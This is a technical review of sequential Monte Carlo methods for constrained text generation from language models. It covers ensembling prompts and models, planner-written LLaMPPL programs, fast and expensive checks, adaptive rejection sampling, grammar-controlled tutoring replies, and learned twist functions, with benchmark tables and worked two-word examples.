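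A program that uses this proposal but drops the weight makes the same kind of error as uncorrected masking. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, using GPT-2 and the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". They collected 200 completions and scored each one by the token-by-token product, rescaled at every step, and by the product of the two full-text probabilities. The token-by-token score was too high for "a great guy" and too low for "Carl Sagan". Words like "a" are plausible after either prompt, so rescaling at each step scores them highly even when they lead to a sentence that is improbable under both.

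As a check, Chan and colleagues scored the same completions under the prompt "My favorite physicist and author is". These scores correlated at 0.96 with the full-text product and 0.09 with the token-by-token product. The check used only one pair of prompts on a 2019 model, but the gap is large.

### Combining several models

Chan and colleagues extend prompt intersection to different models and to other ways of combining probabilities. Besides the product, their programs can target the minimum, average or maximum of the two probabilities, each rescaled to sum to one. The minimum and the product favour texts that are probable under both sources, while the average and the maximum also keep texts that are probable under only one. Models from different companies split text into different tokens, so for these pairs the programs extend each particle one byte at a time.

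If one model is right 80% of the time and another 60%, a text drawn from the equal average of their distributions is right 70% of the time, and better sampling can't change that. The product of the distributions can do better than either model if the models' correct answers coincide more often than their mistakes.

The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4 (14 billion parameters), with ten particles and 100 questions per task. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the runs that combined two prompts on one model, including the runs with the product's largest gain and largest loss.

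| Task and model | Better prompt alone | Minimum | Product | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words, Llama | 37.1 | 43.2 | 41.2 | 37.5 | 35.3 |
| Database queries, Llama | 36.9 | 42.4 | 41.9 | 39.3 | 38.1 |
| School mathematics, Phi | 15.4 | 28.4 | 33.1 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| School mathematics, Qwen | 84.8 | 79.1 | 77.2 | 75.0 | 74.8 |
| Multiple choice (MMLU), Llama | 58.3 | 57.2 | 54.5 | 49.7 | 46.8 |

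The minimum beat the better prompt in nine of the fifteen combinations of task and model, and some of those gains were small, so the paper is too generous in describing the improvement as consistent, with multiple-choice questions as the notable exception. In the school mathematics runs with Qwen, one prompt scored 84.8% and the other 66.8%, and combining them did worse than using the better one alone. Chan and colleagues find that the product helps most on questions where both prompts succeed some of the time. The minimum and the product have a clearer advantage over the average, which holds for most of the runs.

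SMC makes generation considerably slower. For JSON documents, Llama alone took 0.33 seconds per document, compared with 1.93 seconds with the token-by-token product and 4.62 seconds with ten SMC particles. Runs that combined different models byte by byte took 76 to 155 seconds. Chan and colleagues did not test reasoning models, larger frontier models or open-ended writing.

### Programs written by a language model

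Each task still needs its own program. In DisCIPL, a method by Grand and colleagues, a planner language model reads the user's request and writes the program as a LLaMPPL class, which the library runs on a much smaller follower model. If the program crashes, the planner receives the error message and tries again, up to three attempts in all.

The planner was GPT-4o and the follower was Llama-3.2-1B, which has about one billion parameters. The planner's prompt contained a tutorial on LLaMPPL and example programs written by the researchers, who left out the example for the type of task being tested. Besides `step`, the planner had to write a `check` method, which tests whether a finished text meets the requirements.

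The follower uses two prompts. The first, which is used for the proposal, contains the user's instructions, and the program can add notes to it as the text grows, such as the number of characters left. The second is generic, for example "Write a sentence that is grammatically correct and makes sense", and the weights favour texts that are probable under it. The base model in the target distribution is therefore Llama with the generic prompt, and the user's instructions affect the target only through the constraints in the program.

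Grand and colleagues ran the programs with SMC, importance sampling (which never resamples) and rejection sampling. In rejection sampling, the follower writes whole texts and `check` filters them, as in best-of-N. They used 32 particles or attempts for sentences, 8 for paragraphs and 16 for puzzles.

The sentences and paragraphs came from COLLIE, a benchmark of writing tasks with formal constraints. One task asks for a sentence of exactly 82 characters, and another for an 11-word sentence with "Series", "and" and "4" as its fourth, eighth and eleventh words. The researchers wrote the four puzzles themselves:

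- a poem of eight lines with eight words each
- a grant abstract about elephants that avoids 17 words, including "wildlife" and "species"
- a list of brownie ingredients that costs less than $18
- a three-day itinerary for Singapore with at least nine free hours a day

The table shows the share of valid texts. For sentences and paragraphs, the first figure is the plain average over the task types and the second is the paper's overall figure. The overall figures match a calculation that gives more weight to task types with fewer examples. One easy paragraph task, in which every sentence must start with "The", has nine examples and makes up more than half of the overall paragraph score.

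| Method | Sentences | Paragraphs | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B alone | 0.07; 0.04 | 0.38; 0.60 | 0.08 |
| DisCIPL, rejection sampling | 0.20; 0.11 | 0.61; 0.79 | 0.25 |
| DisCIPL, importance sampling | 0.84; 0.87 | 0.66; 0.80 | 0.38 |
| DisCIPL, SMC | 0.76; 0.81 | 0.69; 0.88 | 0.42 |
| SMC, planner also sees the expert program | 0.90; 0.94 | 0.85; 0.89 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.32; 0.24 | 0.80; 0.87 | 0.25 |
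| o1 alone | 0.96; 0.95 | 0.95; 0.99 | 0.82 |

On sentences, a one-billion-parameter model guided by a program did much better than GPT-4o, which wrote the program. Almost all of the advantage comes from counting and word placement. GPT-4o hit the exact character count 7% of the time, against 84% for both DisCIPL with SMC and o1, OpenAI's reasoning model. On paragraphs, the paper reports that DisCIPL matched GPT-4o, but that result depends on the weighting. DisCIPL's unweighted average was well below GPT-4o's.

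The comparison is also somewhat unfair to GPT-4o, because its score is the average over single drafts, without the automatic test that the programs could use. If each draft independently had a 7% chance of being the right length, generating 32 drafts and counting their characters would produce at least one valid sentence about 90% of the time. All the models date from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence of how current models would compare.

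SMC's gain over best-of-N is large when the follower almost never meets the constraint by chance. On the three sentence tasks that involve counting or placing words, best-of-N, which checked 32 complete drafts, succeeded at most 3% of the time, while SMC succeeded at least 81% of the time. Best-of-N can do better when the follower succeeds more often on its own. Llama alone included three given words in a sentence 27% of the time. SMC raised this to 53%, and best-of-N raised it to 78%. Best-of-N also did better on the Singapore itinerary, by 70% to 30%, though each puzzle had only ten runs, so a single run changes the success rate by ten percentage points.

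SMC did badly on the three-word task because the planner chose the wrong step length. The generic prompt doesn't mention the required words, so a particle that has just used one usually has a lower probability than a particle that has used none. Resampling after every word then removes the particles that have made progress, and the success rate fell when the run had more than eight particles. The remedy is to let each step continue until it produces a required word, so that resampling compares particles at the same stage. The planner's instructions explained this at length, but GPT-4o still tended to write word-by-word steps, even when it had seen an expert program for the task.

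Meeting the constraints also made the writing worse. GPT-4o-mini rated the sentences' coherence on a ten-point scale, and the paper's average scores are 5.7 for SMC, 5.3 for importance sampling, 7.7 for o1 and 9.1 for GPT-4o. SMC's lead over importance sampling is expected, because resampling drops openings like "The big brown Glasgow" before they become whole sentences.

### Errors in the planner's programs

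Showing the planner the error message fixed about half of the programs that initially crashed, and further attempts helped less. The paper reports that, overall, 2% of paragraph runs, 6% of sentence runs and 18% of puzzle runs with SMC still ended in an error. Many of these programs combined masks that left no token to choose from, such as one that required punctuation and another that excluded it. Others looped endlessly.

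For the grant abstract, GPT-4o wrote a valid abstract directly 98% of the time, but the programs it wrote produced one in only 20% of SMC runs, and 40% of the runs ended in an error. When GPT-4o could see the expert program, the success rate rose to 60% and no runs ended in an error.

Some faulty programs run without crashing. The planner wrote one to generate sentences ending with particular words, including "Oxford". The program converted each new word to lower case before comparing it with "Oxford", so it never found a match. The follower wrote the first two sentences correctly, then continued the third until it reached the token limit. Another program was meant to produce sentences of exactly 102 characters. It masked tokens correctly to reach 102, but then forced a punctuation mark, which made every sentence one character too long.

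The program for the 102-character task targeted 103-character sentences, and SMC was sampling from that target as intended, so more particles would not have helped. The weights can't reveal such a mistake, so they can't confirm that a program written by a model matches what the user asked for. A separate test of the finished text can catch it. Grand and colleagues found that the planner's `check` methods agreed closely with the benchmark's own tests, so GPT-4o was better at writing a test for valid text than at writing the steps to produce it.

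## Checking grammars, code and molecules during generation

Programs already exist to test many kinds of finished formal text, such as parsers for query languages, the Python interpreter and chemistry libraries. Using such a test during generation is harder, because it has to give sensible results on half-finished text and be fast enough to run at every step. Loula and colleagues designed their SMC system for tests that are too slow to use in a mask.

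### Cheap and expensive checks

Before each draw, masking has to determine which tokens in the vocabulary are allowed, and vocabularies often exceed 100,000 tokens. Good algorithms exist for grammars, because a parser can work out all the permitted next characters at once. But running a half-written program 100,000 times to choose one token takes too much computation.

Loula and colleagues therefore divide the potentials into two groups. The cheap ones go into the proposal as a mask. The system applies the expensive ones only to the token that each particle has actually drawn, and they change only the particle's weight:

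new weight = old weight × L(s) × Φ_exp(s + token) / Φ_exp(s)

Here L(s) is the share of the base model's next-token probability that the mask keeps, and it corrects the distortion from masking, as in the two-word example. The fraction accounts for the checks that take more compute. For a yes/no check, it equals 1 while the text keeps passing and 0 when the text first fails.

Loula and colleagues illustrate the division with a database that has one table of singers and another of concerts. The grammar includes only the database's column names, and no table has a `song_id` column, so the mask blocks `SELECT song_id FROM singer`. The mask allows `SELECT singer_id FROM concert`, although `singer_id` belongs to the singer table. The slower check detects this mistake and sets the weight to zero.

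A check that takes a lot of compute must never reject a partial text that could still become valid, so each one runs only at suitable points. The SQL check runs only after the query has named its tables. The Python check cuts the program back to its last complete statement and runs what remains, and the SMC loop resamples after whole lines instead of tokens.

Even a grammar check is slow when it covers the whole vocabulary. To save time, the system spells out a path one character at a time, guided by the model and the grammar, and collects every token it passes. Spelling "sing", for example, might collect "s", "sin" and "sing". The system divides each collected token's probability by the chance of collecting that token, then draws one token in proportion to these ratios. The sum of the ratios is an unbiased estimate of L(s), so using it in the weight doesn't change the target.

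### Four tasks and seven methods

Loula and colleagues tested the system on four tasks. In goal inference, the model reads an English description of how some blocks should end up and translates it into a formal planning language. In the molecule task, it reads 20 molecules written in SMILES, a notation that represents a molecule as a line of characters, and writes a new one. The other two tasks are writing Python code for data science and turning questions into database queries (text-to-SQL).

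| Task | Base model | Cheap check | Expensive check | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal inference | Llama 3.1 8B | Syntax of the planning language | Simulate a correct plan and compare the result with the stated goal | Match with the true goal |
| Molecules | Llama 3.1 8B | SMILES syntax | Test whether the atoms' bonds are chemically possible | Drug-likeness, from 0 to 1 |
| Data-science code | Llama 70B | None | Run the code on a test case and look for errors | Passes the benchmark's tests |
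| Text-to-SQL | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | SQL syntax and existing names | Test whether each column belongs to its table | Same result as the reference query |

The seven methods combine four parts: the grammar mask, the weight correction L(s), the computationally intensive check and resampling. The methods that use weights or checks each used ten particles. Their score is the expected score of one text drawn from the final population according to its weights. The programming task has no grammar results because the base model already wrote syntactically valid Python.

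| Method | Goal inference | Molecules | Code | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.063 | 0.132 | 0.213 | 0.531 |
| Mask | 0.086 | 0.189 | – | 0.559 |
| Mask, correction | 0.083 | 0.228 | – | 0.597 |
| Mask, correction, resampling | 0.401 | 0.205 | – | 0.596 |
| Mask, expensive check | 0.289 | 0.392 | – | 0.581 |
| Mask, expensive check, correction | 0.257 | 0.404 | 0.346 | 0.618 |
| All four parts (full SMC) | 0.419 | 0.577 | 0.407 | 0.620 |

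### Which parts helped

Full SMC scored highest on every task, but some of its parts contributed much more than others. The mask alone brought small gains. The weight correction, the original reason for using SMC instead of masking, also made little difference. It added almost 0.04 on SQL, with or without the compute-intensive check. On molecules it added 0.04 without the check and 0.01 with it. On goal inference it lowered the score slightly in both cases, though within the margin of error. Loula and colleagues suggest that masking may distort formal languages less than it distorts English prose.

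The compute-heavy check helped most on molecules. Adding it to the mask doubled the score, and adding it to a run that already used resampling raised the score from 0.205 to 0.577. On goal inference, adding it to plain masking more than tripled the score. But with the correction and resampling already in place, it raised the score only from 0.401 to 0.419, and the two 95% intervals overlap almost completely.

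Resampling made no difference on SQL. On molecules it helped only when combined with the compute-heavy check, which makes sense because copying particles helps only if the weights indicate which ones are promising. On code it raised the score by 0.06, but the intervals overlapped.

The goal-inference results are harder to explain. Masking with the correction scored 0.083, and adding resampling raised that to 0.401. The two methods have the same target distribution, so their scores should converge with enough particles. But between 5 and 50 particles, the score without resampling fell from 0.106 to 0.069, while the score with resampling rose from 0.310 to 0.595. At least one method must still have been far from the target distribution at 50 particles.

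Resampling lets full SMC use fewer particles. On molecules, five particles with resampling scored 0.552, against 0.389 for fifty without it. On SQL and code, five did about as well as fifty, and on goal inference ten did slightly better than fifty. Full SMC also made small models competitive with larger ones. With a one-billion-parameter Llama it scored 0.517 on molecules, where the eight-billion-parameter model with a mask scored 0.189. The exception was SQL, where the small model with full SMC scored only 0.348, well below the larger model unaided.

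The goal-inference check simulates a plan known to achieve the correct goal, so it already contains information about the answer. The programming check uses less information than it could. It looks only for runtime errors, so a program that runs without errors but computes the wrong thing keeps its full weight.

### Closeness to the target and correctness

The paper's abstract attributes the higher scores to better approximation of the target distribution. To test this, Loula and colleagues took one representative problem per task, ran 100 trials of each method that uses the computationally expensive check, and estimated the KL divergence from the method's output to the target. All estimates for a given problem include the same unknown constant, so they can be used to rank methods on that problem but can't be compared across problems.

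Sampling without the weight correction was significantly further from the target on all four problems. Resampling brought the output closer for goal inference and code, but made no significant difference for molecules and SQL. These results fit the scores reasonably well for most tasks, but not for molecules. There, resampling raised the drug-likeness score from 0.404 to 0.577 without significantly changing the divergence, while the weight correction reduced the divergence and hardly changed the score. With only one problem per task, this is at most suggestive evidence that better sampling causes better answers.

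Loula and colleagues also tested whether texts with more weight are more often right. They grouped texts with the same meaning, summed the weights in each group and correlated the totals with task scores.

| Method | Goal inference | Molecules | Code | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask, correction | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.81 |
| Mask, expensive check, correction | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Full SMC | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.81 |

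A reader of the log from a molecule run could therefore take a high weight as a good sign. In a programming run, a high weight would be only a weak sign, probably because the check catches only crashes. A weight measures how well a text fits the base model and the potentials, so it reflects correctness only to the extent that they do.

The more computationally demanding checks added little time, averaging 0.3 milliseconds per token for molecules, 7 for code, 11 for goal inference and 31 for SQL. They run on an ordinary processor, and most can give a new result only at the end of a clause or statement, so the system can reuse the previous result until then. These figures don't include the extra computation needed to generate ten texts instead of one.

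### Testing only a few tokens

Dividing checks into fast and slow ones leaves the programmer with some work, and the fast checks must still cover many tokens. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems for yes/no constraints. Its sampler draws tokens with the same probabilities as masking would but tests only a few of them, so even a slow check can be used in the proposal.

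The sampler starts by drawing a token from the base model and testing it. If the token is invalid, the sampler removes it, rescales the remaining probabilities and draws again. It never tests the same invalid token twice, so the number of rejections can't exceed the number of invalid tokens, and is usually far smaller. An invalid token with probability p gets tested only if it comes up before any valid one, which happens with probability p / (p + L), where L is again the total probability of the valid tokens. If the valid tokens hold 90% of the probability, the sampler rejects on average at most one token for every nine it accepts, even if the other 10% is spread over 100,000 invalid tokens.

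The SMC weight needs L, and computing it exactly would mean testing the whole vocabulary after all. Lipkin and colleagues estimate it instead. After accepting a token, the sampler puts it back and continues drawing until it accepts a second one, which it uses only for the estimate:

estimate of L = (1 − r) / (n + 1)

Here r is the total probability of the tokens it rejected before the first acceptance, and n is the total number of tokens it rejected across both rounds.

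In the two-word example, a text that starts with A has one valid continuation with probability 0.01. Suppose that a single forbidden word has the other 0.99. There are three possible outcomes:

| What the sampler draws | Probability | Estimate of L |
|---|---|---|
| The forbidden word in the first round | 0.99 | 0.01 / 2 = 0.005 |
| The forbidden word in the second round | 0.0099 | 1 / 2 = 0.5 |
| Only the valid word | 0.0001 | 1 |

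The average, weighted by these probabilities, is exactly 0.01, so the estimate is unbiased and the SMC run keeps its target distribution. But about one time in a hundred, the estimate is at least fifty times too high, and a text starting with A gets more than half the weight that a text starting with B should have. Lipkin and colleagues describe the estimates as low-variance overall, but this example is close to the worst case because a forbidden word takes nearly all the probability.

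In one task, the model had to write strings that match complicated patterns, and the checker could not be compiled into a fast mask. Testing every token took 6.91 seconds per string, while the new sampler took 0.13, about fifty times less, with no loss of accuracy. The sampler checked two or three tokens on most steps. It checks more as the KL divergence between the constrained and unconstrained next-token distributions grows, so it is faster with a model that already tends to follow the rule. The fiftyfold gain applies to checks written as arbitrary code, because systems that precompile a grammar into a mask are already much faster than testing token by token.

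Lipkin and colleagues then compared three ways of using a check on five tasks. The first generates a single text with the new sampler and ignores the weights, which is equivalent to masking. The second runs SMC with ten particles, draws from the base model, and sets a particle's weight to zero if it fails the check. The third runs SMC with five particles and uses the new sampler as the proposal. Each cell shows the score, then the seconds per example.

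| Task | Base model | One text, no weights | SMC, check after drawing | SMC, check in proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-SQL | 0.530; 0.79 | 0.569; 1.07 | 0.596; 2.89 | 0.608; 5.33 |
| JSON | 0.683; 2.37 | 0.781; 3.78 | 0.866; 6.31 | 0.903; 10.51 |
| Goal inference | 0.032; 1.07 | 0.180; 0.77 | 0.479; 3.20 | 0.528; 2.62 |
| Molecules | 0.150; 0.52 | 0.568; 0.58 | 0.549; 2.04 | 0.568; 1.52 |
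| Pattern matching | 0.570; 0.10 | 0.993; 0.13 | 0.796; 0.20 | 0.990; 0.36 |

Putting the check into the proposal gave the highest or joint highest score on every task except pattern matching, where it scored almost the same as a single text. The paper also claims, based on runs with different numbers of particles, that this form of SMC is faster than the other at a given accuracy. But at the settings in the table, it was slower on three of the five tasks despite using half as many particles.

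On molecules and pattern matching, a single unweighted text did as well as five weighted particles. Lipkin and colleagues note that the checks for these tasks are exact, meaning they allow a partial text only if some valid text can follow, so a particle can't reach a dead end. But the scores don't show whether the distribution is right, because even an exact mask can distort it, as in the two-word example.

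### Grammar exercises from very small models

Loula and colleagues' system is available as the GenLM Control library, which also includes the sampler by Lipkin and colleagues. A programmer writes each potential as a Python class with two methods: `prefix`, which scores the partial text at every step, and `complete`, which scores the finished text once. The programmer then decides whether to build the potential into the proposal or use it only for reweighting.

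*Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* applies the library to chatbots for people learning English. The chatbot's reply has to contain a particular construction, such as "enjoy" followed by a verb in "-ing". A mask doesn't help here, because almost any unfinished reply could still include "enjoy swimming". Instead, the `prefix` method runs a simple text search for a cue, here the word "enjoy", and reduces a penalty once it appears. At the end, `complete` parses the sentence to check for the construction, which rules out replies like "enjoy the sun". The particles are sampled from the base model, and the potentials only reweight them.

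The first test covered five constructions, with hand-written potentials and GPT-5-nano as the judge. Qwen 2 0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, produced the target construction 58% of the time with one particle and 98% with eight. In an earlier study, Llama 3.3 70B reached 96% with prompting and a second attempt when a reply was unsuitable. GPT-5-nano scored those earlier replies at only 86%, so the small model's lead may be larger than two percentage points.

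Part of this gain comes from having several attempts. When the researchers switched off the `prefix` scores and only filtered finished replies, the same model reached 82% with eight attempts and 91% with 32. Steering during generation accounts for the rest. With steering, the eight-particle score fell only to 94% when a second constraint limited the vocabulary to about 3,400 beginners' word forms.

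In the next test, Llama 3.1 8B had to use up to six constructions, chosen from a list of 29, in a single reply. GPT-5.4 wrote the potentials, following the method of Grand and colleagues. A script repaired common coding errors, and the researchers rewrote the potentials for eight constructions by hand after noticing low scores in early runs. The average success rate across the different numbers of constructions rose from 49% with one particle to 78% with 32. The best earlier method, which needed a trained classifier for each construction, reached 69% under the same judge.

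Replies with many required constructions can read oddly. One with six targets includes the phrase "can't you just imagine sipping whiskey in a cup". On a small sample with six targets and 32 particles, human raters found 60% of the constructions, while GPT-5-nano, the automatic judge, found 67%. Generation also slows down. With 32 particles, the 8B model wrote about 60 words per minute, slower than most learners read.

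In both tests, the researchers kept the particle with the highest weight instead of drawing one at random. The results therefore show how often SMC can satisfy a constraint, but provide little evidence about how closely its output follows the target distribution.

Finally, GPT-5.4 wrote potentials for nearly all of the 1,222 skills in the English Grammar Profile, a reference list of what learners can do at each level. This time the researchers ran the repair script but corrected nothing by hand. With 16 particles, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on 89% of the easiest skills and 72% of the upper-intermediate ones. When GPT-5.4 wrote the replies itself, without steering, it scored 95% and 97% on the same two groups.

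## Twist functions that predict how a partial text will end

The `prefix` scores for English grammar work because a word such as "enjoy" is an early sign that the finished reply may contain the right construction. Many potentials give no early signs. A toxicity classifier for stories, or a verifier that marks an answer right or wrong, may only give a meaningful score once the text is complete. Until then, the score for partial texts, ψ, stays at 1. If the base model also proposes the tokens, every particle has a weight of 1 until the last step, so resampling has no basis for favoring any particle and the run amounts to importance sampling with full texts. *Twist, Don't Tilt* (2026) describes the same problem for masked diffusion models, which fill in blanked-out tokens over several rounds instead of writing from left to right.

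Twisted SMC replaces the constant 1 with a twist function, which estimates the average potential of a partial text's completions. A programmer can write one by hand, and the search for "enjoy" was in effect such a twist. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* notes that the weights are more even when the twist tracks the potential well. For cases where nobody knows which early signs predict a high potential, Zhao and colleagues train a neural network as the twist function.

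### The optimal twist

Imagine drawing full texts from the target g and cutting each one off after a few tokens. The probability that the remaining opening is s is a sum over all the ways the text could have continued:

g(s) = Σ p(s) p(rest | s) Φ(s + rest) / Z = p(s) Φ*(s) / Z

As before, Φ*(s) is the average potential of the completions of s. A twist function ψ defines an intermediate target, proportional to p(s) ψ(s), which the population approximates when the program resamples after s. If ψ is Φ* times any positive constant, this target matches the distribution of openings in texts from g. Zhao and colleagues call this choice optimal because resampling then keeps openings about as often as they occur in those texts.

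The optimal twist also satisfies a recursion:

Φ*(s) = Σ p(token | s) Φ*(s + token)

The sum runs over the vocabulary, and for a finished text Φ* equals Φ. In the two-word example, where A has a base probability of 0.9 and B has 0.1, the optimal twists are 0.01 for A and 0.9 for B. The recursion gives 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.099 for the empty text, which is Z. The recursion also gives a condition that a learned twist should meet, which one of the training methods below uses, but it doesn't make Φ* easier to compute for long texts.

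A program could instead estimate Φ*(s) by having the base model complete s several times and averaging the potentials. With ten particles, 500 tokens and 50 completions at every step, one run would require 250,000 completions. The estimates can also be poor. For a text that starts with A, there is a 61% chance that none of the 50 completions is valid, which makes the estimate zero. *Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion* (2026) reports the same trade-off in diffusion models for discrete data, where more completions improved the results but increased the running time proportionally. A trained twist network replaces the completions with a single pass.

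### Drawing tokens with the twist

The program can use a twist in the weights, where it determines which particles survive resampling. It can also use it in the proposal, where it affects which tokens the particles draw in the first place. Zhao and colleagues call the second version the twist-induced proposal:

q(token | s) = p(token | s) ψ(s + token) / Σ p(token′ | s) ψ(s + token′)

They prove that, for a given twist, this proposal minimises the variance of the incremental weight for one step. Substituting it into the weight formula leaves

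incremental weight = Σ p(token′ | s) ψ(s + token′) / ψ(s)

The drawn token no longer appears, so a particle's weight at this step doesn't depend on which token it draws. With the optimal twist, the recursion makes the numerator equal to Φ*(s). The incremental weight is therefore 1 at every step except the first, where it is Z because ψ is 1 for the empty text.

In the two-word example, this proposal draws B with probability 0.09 / 0.099, or 91%, which matches the target. Every finished text has a weight of 0.099, so the estimate of Z is exact and even a single particle gives a true sample from g.

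The optimal twist is less useful if the program uses it only to weight particles. With masking as the proposal, nine out of ten particles still draw A on average. The twist lets the program favour B after the first word instead of the second, but in 35% of ten-particle runs no particle draws B.

The twist-induced proposal needs ψ for every possible next token, so Zhao and colleagues design the twist network to output all these values in one pass, as a language model does with its probabilities. The last token is harder because the true potential Φ may come from a separate classifier, which would have to read one full text for each token in the vocabulary. They therefore use a learned approximation of Φ to draw the last token, run the classifier only on the finished particles, and correct the weights for the difference.

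The optimality proof also assumes that the program resamples after every token. If it resamples after every ten tokens, or only when the effective sample size falls too low, the best proposal would choose all the tokens between two resampling steps jointly. That would require summing over every possible sequence of those tokens, which usually takes too much computation.

### What a wrong twist does

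A learned twist is an estimate, but its errors cancel in the final weights, as they do for any score of partial texts. As the number of particles grows, the output approaches g even if the twist is bad, but with few particles, a bad twist can give worse results than no twist.

Suppose a badly trained twist gives A a value of 0.5 and B a value of 0.05. The table compares three ways of choosing the first word in ten-particle runs where the program draws the second word with a mask.

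| Proposal for the first word | Chance of B per draw | Chance that no particle has B | Final weight of an A text | Final weight of a B text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 35% | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| Optimal twist | 91% | 1 in 26 billion | 0.099 | 0.099 |
| Wrong twist | 1.1% | 90% | 0.0091 | 8.2 |

With the wrong twist, nine runs in ten return only texts that start with A. The texts in each of these runs all have equal weights, and the runs estimate Z at about a tenth of its true value. A run with one text that starts with B estimates Z at 0.83, about eight times too high.

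Keeping the wrong twist out of the proposal doesn't solve the problem. If nine particles have drawn A from the base model and one has drawn B, the B text has 1.1% of the weight after the first word. Resampling at that point, before the true potential is applied, drops the B text 90% of the time, even though it is the most promising one.

A twist of exactly zero is worse still, because if the program gives zero to an opening that could lead to a valid text, it can never produce that text, however many particles it runs. *Twist, Don't Tilt* rules this out by defining every twist before the last step to be positive. An estimate from a small sample of completions, like the 50 for A above, breaks this rule whenever all the completions fail.

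### Learning from positive and negative samples

Zhao and colleagues propose a training method called contrastive twist learning. For each text length t, it measures the KL divergence from the target's distribution of t-token openings to the twist's intermediate target, and training minimises the sum of these divergences:

loss = Σₜ KL( g(s) ‖ π(s) ), where π(s) is proportional to p(s) ψ(s)

In this direction, the KL divergence is large when π gives little probability to openings that are common under g, which resampling would wrongly drop. Each length has its own term, so Zhao and colleagues hope that a twist that is still poor for short openings won't prune texts that would have done well in the end.

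To reduce the loss, training moves the network's parameters in the direction

(average of ∇ log ψ(s) over g) − (average of ∇ log ψ(s) over π)

where ∇ log ψ(s) is the change in the parameters that raises log ψ(s) fastest. The first average comes from the term in the KL divergence that contains log ψ(s), and the second comes from the constant that makes π sum to one. One training step therefore works as follows:

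1. Collect positive samples, which are texts from the target g, and cut them to each length.
2. Collect negative samples, which are openings distributed according to the current π.
3. Raise log ψ on the positive samples and lower it on the negative ones.

In the two-word example, suppose training starts with a twist of 1 for both first words. Under g, 9% of texts start with A, but under π, 90% do. The update for log ψ(A) is proportional to 0.09 − 0.90 = −0.81, and the update for log ψ(B) is proportional to +0.81. Training raises ψ(B) and lowers ψ(A) until the two distributions agree, which happens when ψ(B) is 90 times ψ(A). The method learns only this ratio, which is enough because multiplying the twists for all partial texts of the same length by a constant doesn't change the intermediate target.

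The negative samples are fairly easy to get because the program can draw openings from the base model or the twist-induced proposal and weight them by p(s) ψ(s) / q(s). Positive samples are harder to get because sampling from g is the problem the twist is meant to solve. If the base model satisfies the constraint reasonably often, rejection sampling provides exact positive samples, and later sampling with the trained twist takes much less computation.

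In infilling, the model has to write a passage that leads into a given ending. The program can get training samples by having the base model write a longer text and treating its last few tokens as the given ending. The tokens before them are then an exact sample from the target distribution for that ending. Zhao and colleagues use these samples to train one twist network that takes the ending as an input, instead of a new network for each ending.

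For other targets, the program runs SMC with the current twist and uses the resulting population as approximate positive samples. It weights the finished texts by their true potential, which brings information about the target into the training. The weights for negative samples use only the twist's own values. But weighting by the true potential can only favor good texts that are already in the population. If all ten texts in a batch start with A, the positive and negative samples have the same first word, and the twist learns nothing about B from that step.

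### Three other training methods

Zhao and colleagues compared contrastive learning with three methods adapted from earlier work. All four methods would ideally learn the optimal twist, but they need different data.

| Method | What training does | Texts it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twist learning | Matches the twist's distribution of openings to the target's | Samples from the target and from the twist's own intermediate targets |
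| Soft Q-learning | Makes each twist agree with the twists one token later | Any texts |
| SIXO | Trains a classifier to tell the target's openings from the base model's | Samples from the target and from the base model |
| FUDGE | Trains a classifier to predict whether a completion will meet the constraint | Openings from any source, completed by the base model |

Soft Q-learning applies the recursion directly. It penalises the squared difference between log ψ(s) and the log of Σ p(token | s) ψ(s + token), and at the end of the text it compares log ψ with log Φ. Each update holds the later values fixed and adjusts only ψ(s). Soft Q-learning never needs samples from g, but it uses the true potential only at the last token, so the twist for the first word can be accurate only once the twists for all later positions are.

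SIXO (Lawson and colleagues, 2022) trains a classifier to distinguish openings drawn from g from openings drawn from the base model p. With equal numbers of each, the ideal classifier's odds that an opening s came from g are g(s) / p(s), which is proportional to Φ*(s). In the two-word example, the odds are about 9.1 for B and 0.10 for A, so their ratio is again 90. The negative samples come directly from the base model and need no weighting.

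FUDGE, by Yang and Klein (2021), trains a network to predict the final score from the opening of a text, instead of comparing distributions. To produce the training examples, the base model completes each opening and the potential scores the result. The completions have to come from the base model because Φ* is an average over its continuations. When the base model almost never meets the constraint, nearly all the training examples are failures.

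A learned twist can also be used outside SMC. Mudgal and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks, called prefix scorers, and used them to pick the best of several candidate continuations, block by block. Zhao and colleagues point out that always picking the best doesn't sample from the target, even with the optimal twist. In the two-word example, this method would choose B whenever B was among the candidates, although 9% of the target's texts start with A.

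### Twists as value functions

Soft Q-learning comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a system to choose actions that earn a high reward. For a language model, each action is the next token, and a reward model may score the finished text with a number r(x). Chasing the reward alone could turn the model's output into nonsense that happens to score well. A common remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. Training then looks for the distribution q that maximises

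average of r(x) under q − (1/β) KL( q ‖ p )

where a larger β gives the reward more influence. The best q is a target distribution of the kind that SMC uses. Let the potential be Φ(x) = e^(βr(x)), with g and Z defined from it as usual. Writing r(x) as (1/β) log Φ(x) and collecting the logarithms turns the objective into

(1/β) [ log Z − KL( q ‖ g ) ]

Z doesn't depend on q, and the KL divergence is zero when q = g and positive otherwise, so the maximum is at q = g. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalising a model's output, derives the same solution by setting the derivative of the objective to zero. It uses β for the strength of the penalty, which is 1/β here. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) describes the optimum as an energy-based model, a physics term for a distribution that gives lower-energy states more probability. The energy is the negative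 of the reward.

Reinforcement learning with this penalty and SMC can therefore target the same distribution. Reinforcement learning changes the network's weights so that ordinary sampling comes close to g, while SMC keeps the weights fixed and does extra computation each time it generates a text. Both depend strongly on β. With β = 10, one extra point of reward multiplies a text's probability relative to the base model by about 22,000.

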